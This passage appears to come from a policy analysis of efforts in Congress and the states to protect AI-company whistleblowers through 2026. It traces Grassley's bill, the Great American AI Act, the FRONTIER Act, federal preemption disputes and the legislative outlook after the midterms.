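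The Trump administration also said that a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back in its competition with China. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, wanted to give developers "clear rules of the road" (quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

These arguments are stronger for rules about models than for rules about retaliation. A frontier developer may train one model for the whole country, so one state's strict testing rule can affect what the developer does everywhere. A California ban on firing whistleblowers applies to staff in California, and the company can obey it without changing the model. Large employers already follow different employment laws in different states.

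A national whistleblower law would still clearly benefit employees. Today two engineers at the same company who discover the same danger may have different rights because one works in San Francisco and the other in New York. Congress could fix this by setting a minimum level of protection that states may exceed. The letter's signatories wanted Grassley's bill to be that kind of "federal floor", which wouldn't require preempting state AI laws.

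### The executive order and a bill in Utah

Nine days after the letter, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also threatened to withhold certain federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the administration would not target state laws on children's online safety. Governors of both parties objected, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, who said an executive order "can't block states".

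As DeSantis said, the order repealed nothing. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, likewise argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. SB 53 took effect on schedule, three weeks after the order. To displace it without a new statute, the administration would have to persuade a court that it conflicted with existing federal law or the Constitution. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still listed as a question to watch whether the task force would win a court ruling before Congress acted.

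But pressure can change state law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had decided the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against it.

The administration opposed a Utah bill that would have protected whistleblowers. HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the letter helped stop the bill, which died in the state Senate.

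The White House rejected the whole bill, including the whistleblower clause, though it may have had no objection to the right to sue. The whistleblower clauses in SB 1047 failed in much the same way when Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### The Great American AI Act

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would have created federal rules. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the largest frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Companies that didn't comply could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

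Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protections. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists them among the provisions that the draft took from existing bipartisan bills. Sayidali and colleagues welcomed them more cautiously than Grassley's bill or his defense amendment, calling the act a substantial step forward only "to an extent".

In return, the draft would have preempted state laws on how companies build AI models. The ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

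This was close to the trade that the whistleblower groups had rejected in December, but employees would have got more in return than under the 2025 moratorium. An engineer in any state who saw her company skip a required audit could have reported it as a breach of federal law. The larger fines would also have made an award program more realistic. A company fined the maximum for thirty days would owe $30 million, and if Congress chose to pay awards, a 15 percent share would be $4.5 million.

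Lau and colleagues list civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labor groups among the draft's critics. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". A group of 203 state lawmakers, Fiefia among them, from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze on June 16 and predicted that technology companies "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

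Their fear is plausible for SB 53. Its rules on frameworks and incident reports look like rules about building models, but the part that forbids retaliation is employment law. A company sued by a fired employee could argue that the federal ban covered the whole act. Even if the company lost that argument, the employee might wait a long time for a ruling.

### The amendment to the defense bill

Later in June, Grassley and Coons offered amendment 6115 to the defense bill, with nearly the same protections as Grassley's bill. The amendment avoided the two problems that had slowed other proposals, because it didn't depend on preemption and could reach the full Senate without a vote in Cassidy's committee. Congress also passes the defense bill every year, whereas most bills never get a vote. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of getting a vote.

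Offering the amendment did not add it to the bill, so it was still uncertain whether the protections would become law. Senators had already submitted more than 6,000 other amendments in that two-year Congress. The protections still had to get into the Senate's text, survive negotiations with the House and remain in the final bill that both chambers passed. At each stage, leaders could drop them to avoid delaying the military budget.

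### The FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act was too broad to move as one bill. According to Saxena, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan divided it, and in July the House Science Committee approved 11 bills containing most of the package. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors, two from each party.

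Obernolte and Trahan probably left the whistleblower protections out of the FRONTIER Act. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the bill as containing only one part of the earlier draft. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) summarizes the bill's audits, new under secretary for AI security and power to suspend dangerous development, but doesn't mention whistleblower protections. Four weeks after the bill appeared, Sayidali and colleagues still cited the June draft as the other federal proposal with such protections.

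The committee assignments also suggest that the bill lacks whistleblower protections. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill only to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. A bill that sent workers' complaints to the Labor Department, as Grassley's does, would normally go to the committee on labor as well. The FRONTIER Act could still contain a short clause protecting whistleblowers, but specialists on whistleblowing would be unlikely to overlook one.

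The omission would be surprising given the sponsors' records. Obernolte had sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, and in 2024 Trahan had questioned OpenAI about its treatment of whistleblowers. They may have wanted to avoid sending the bill to another committee, or expected the whistleblower protections to pass separately.

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would leave generally applicable state law in place. The bill as introduced has no whistleblower clause. If it passed in that form and the engineer in San Francisco reported her company for breaking one of the bill's new federal duties, California's general whistleblower law would still protect her. An engineer in a state without such a law might have no protection.

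SB 53's whistleblower sections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three areas. The internal channel that SB 53 requires is the least certain to survive, because a company could call it a form of incident reporting and argue that federal law had displaced it.

### The attempt at unanimous consent

In September 2026, AI safety suddenly became a major topic in Washington. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could soon escape human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several competing companies agreed. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

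Coxon's warning would have been a poor fit for Grassley's bill. He issued it publicly, and it probably wasn't specific enough, since most of it concerned what future systems might do. But it gave members of Congress a reason to return to existing bills.

According to WLRN, the House had only the week of September 14 before a break that would last until after the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their models. Under that procedure, a bill passes without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Kennedy as saying that passing an AI bill before the elections "would be impossible", and that the same was likely true of the post-election session.

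Grassley tried the same procedure for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in late September and failed, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The article, published on November 5, gives no exact date, names no objector and doesn't explain why the attempt failed. It adds only that the bill was still pending. This is weak evidence, because the article covers the attempt in one sentence and misdescribes the bill's time limits, giving six years for a claim and omitting the first deadline of 90 days.

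If the account is right, at least one senator was unwilling to let the bill through at that moment, but the attempt is weak evidence of how many opposed it. Senators may object because they dislike a bill, want changes, or think a committee should examine it first. They can also object privately, since party leaders usually ask senators' offices in advance whether anyone objects, and a private objection can stop a request before it reaches the floor.

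Grassley's bill had gone to Cassidy's committee, which does not appear to have voted on it, so he was asking senators to skip committee approval as well as the debate. The Congressional Record also includes a request by Senator Gary Peters for unanimous consent to take up a bill on whistleblower protection for contractors, but that bill was already on the Senate's calendar, where bills normally go after a committee approves them.

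### Why the bill waited so long

By late September 2026, Grassley's bill had been before the Senate for 16 months. It had sponsors from both parties and support from 22 organizations, and no senator was known to oppose it.

Committee jurisdiction probably explains most of the delay. The bill was in Cassidy's committee, not Grassley's, and both of Grassley's moves in 2026 were ways around that committee. As chair, Cassidy could hold up the bill, but jurisdiction doesn't explain why he would. He may have opposed it or had other priorities.

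Lack of floor time matters much less for this bill than for the larger packages. It explains why the House could do little in September 2026, but not why the Senate held no vote in the year before that. Passing a bill by unanimous consent takes only minutes, and the defense bill was going to take up the Senate's time anyway.

Preemption clearly slowed the House proposals. It was the most disputed part of the Great American AI Act, and it remained disputed after the FRONTIER Act replaced that draft. Grassley's bill doesn't depend on preemption, so the dispute could have delayed it only indirectly, for example if supporters of preemption wanted to save popular whistleblower protections for a larger deal. Broadband Breakfast raises the possibility of such a deal, asking whether the industry would accept audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections in exchange for preemption. There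 is no direct evidence that anyone held up Grassley's bill for that reason.

Senators who might have pushed for the bill were also busy with larger ones. Amy Klobuchar, one of its original cosponsors, was negotiating a general AI safety bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee. Those talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Blackburn was promoting her national rulebook. The whistleblower protections might have become law as part of either bill, so a separate vote seemed less urgent.

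Opposition is the hardest explanation to judge. Blackburn accuses large technology companies of spending tens of millions of dollars to fight internet regulation, and The Information has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against whistleblower bills. But private lobbying leaves little evidence, and the companies' public positions in 2026 were moving toward more oversight. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) stresses Trump's opposition to regulation. Republican leaders may have been reluctant to send him an AI bill, even one that did not regulate how developers build their models.

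California had fewer of these obstacles. Wiener's bill went through the committees that could approve it, and the legislature didn't have to decide whether one level of government should overrule another. Wiener still had to narrow the whistleblower clauses shortly before the final vote. Grassley's bill never got far enough for its sponsors to have to make that kind of compromise.

### Where things stood in December 2026

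| Measure | Whistleblower protection | Effect on state AI laws | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | No general ban | Pending in the Senate |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes | Three-year ban on state laws about building models | Divided into separate bills |
| Grassley and Coons amendment | Nearly identical to Grassley's bill | No general ban | Depended on the final defense bill |
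| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Probably not | Ban on new state duties in three areas | Under revision by Trahan |

The defense bill was the last realistic route in 2026. On December 1, lawmakers were still trying to change its final text, so it was undecided whether the bill would include the whistleblower protections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one prominent effort was to add limits on exports of AI chips to China, which both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported. The whistleblower amendment does not appear to have had similar public support from party leaders.

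In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on the reunited package. That schedule became much less likely when Trahan began rewriting the bill. On November 19 she released an outline that replaced the bill's ban with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

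The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse. Grassley or another sponsor would then have to reintroduce the whistleblower bill under a new number, and it would start again in committee.

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the next Congress, by Lau and colleagues' count. They will choose the committee chairs, so Cassidy will no longer control the labor committee's agenda. Grassley will also lose his chairmanship, but Coons, Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, the bill's Democratic cosponsors from 2025, will be in the majority.

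So far, incoming Democratic leaders have promised investigations more clearly than whistleblower legislation. The subjects Lau and colleagues list from the leaders' public statements include AI companies, chips, data centers and surveillance, but not whistleblower protection. To learn what happened inside AI companies, though, investigators will need employees to talk to them.

Committee jurisdiction may be an obstacle again. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Such a panel might have taken an interest in a bill that is partly labor law and partly technology policy.

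Democrats will also need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate and Democrats will have 56. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. A whistleblower bill with Republican sponsors has a better chance of reaching 60 votes than a broad AI safety law, which is a reason to keep the two separate.

If Congress combines them anyway, someone would have to decide whether a state law is more protective than Trahan's floor, and Broadband Breakfast asks who that would be. Comparing whistleblower laws could be hard. Grassley's bill covers more dangers than SB 53, but SB 53 lets an employee go straight to court and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. If Congress applied the floor to whistleblower protections and a judge compared the two laws as wholes, California's employees could lose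 that channel. They would keep it if the judge compared the laws provision by provision, so the floor's wording would matter to them.
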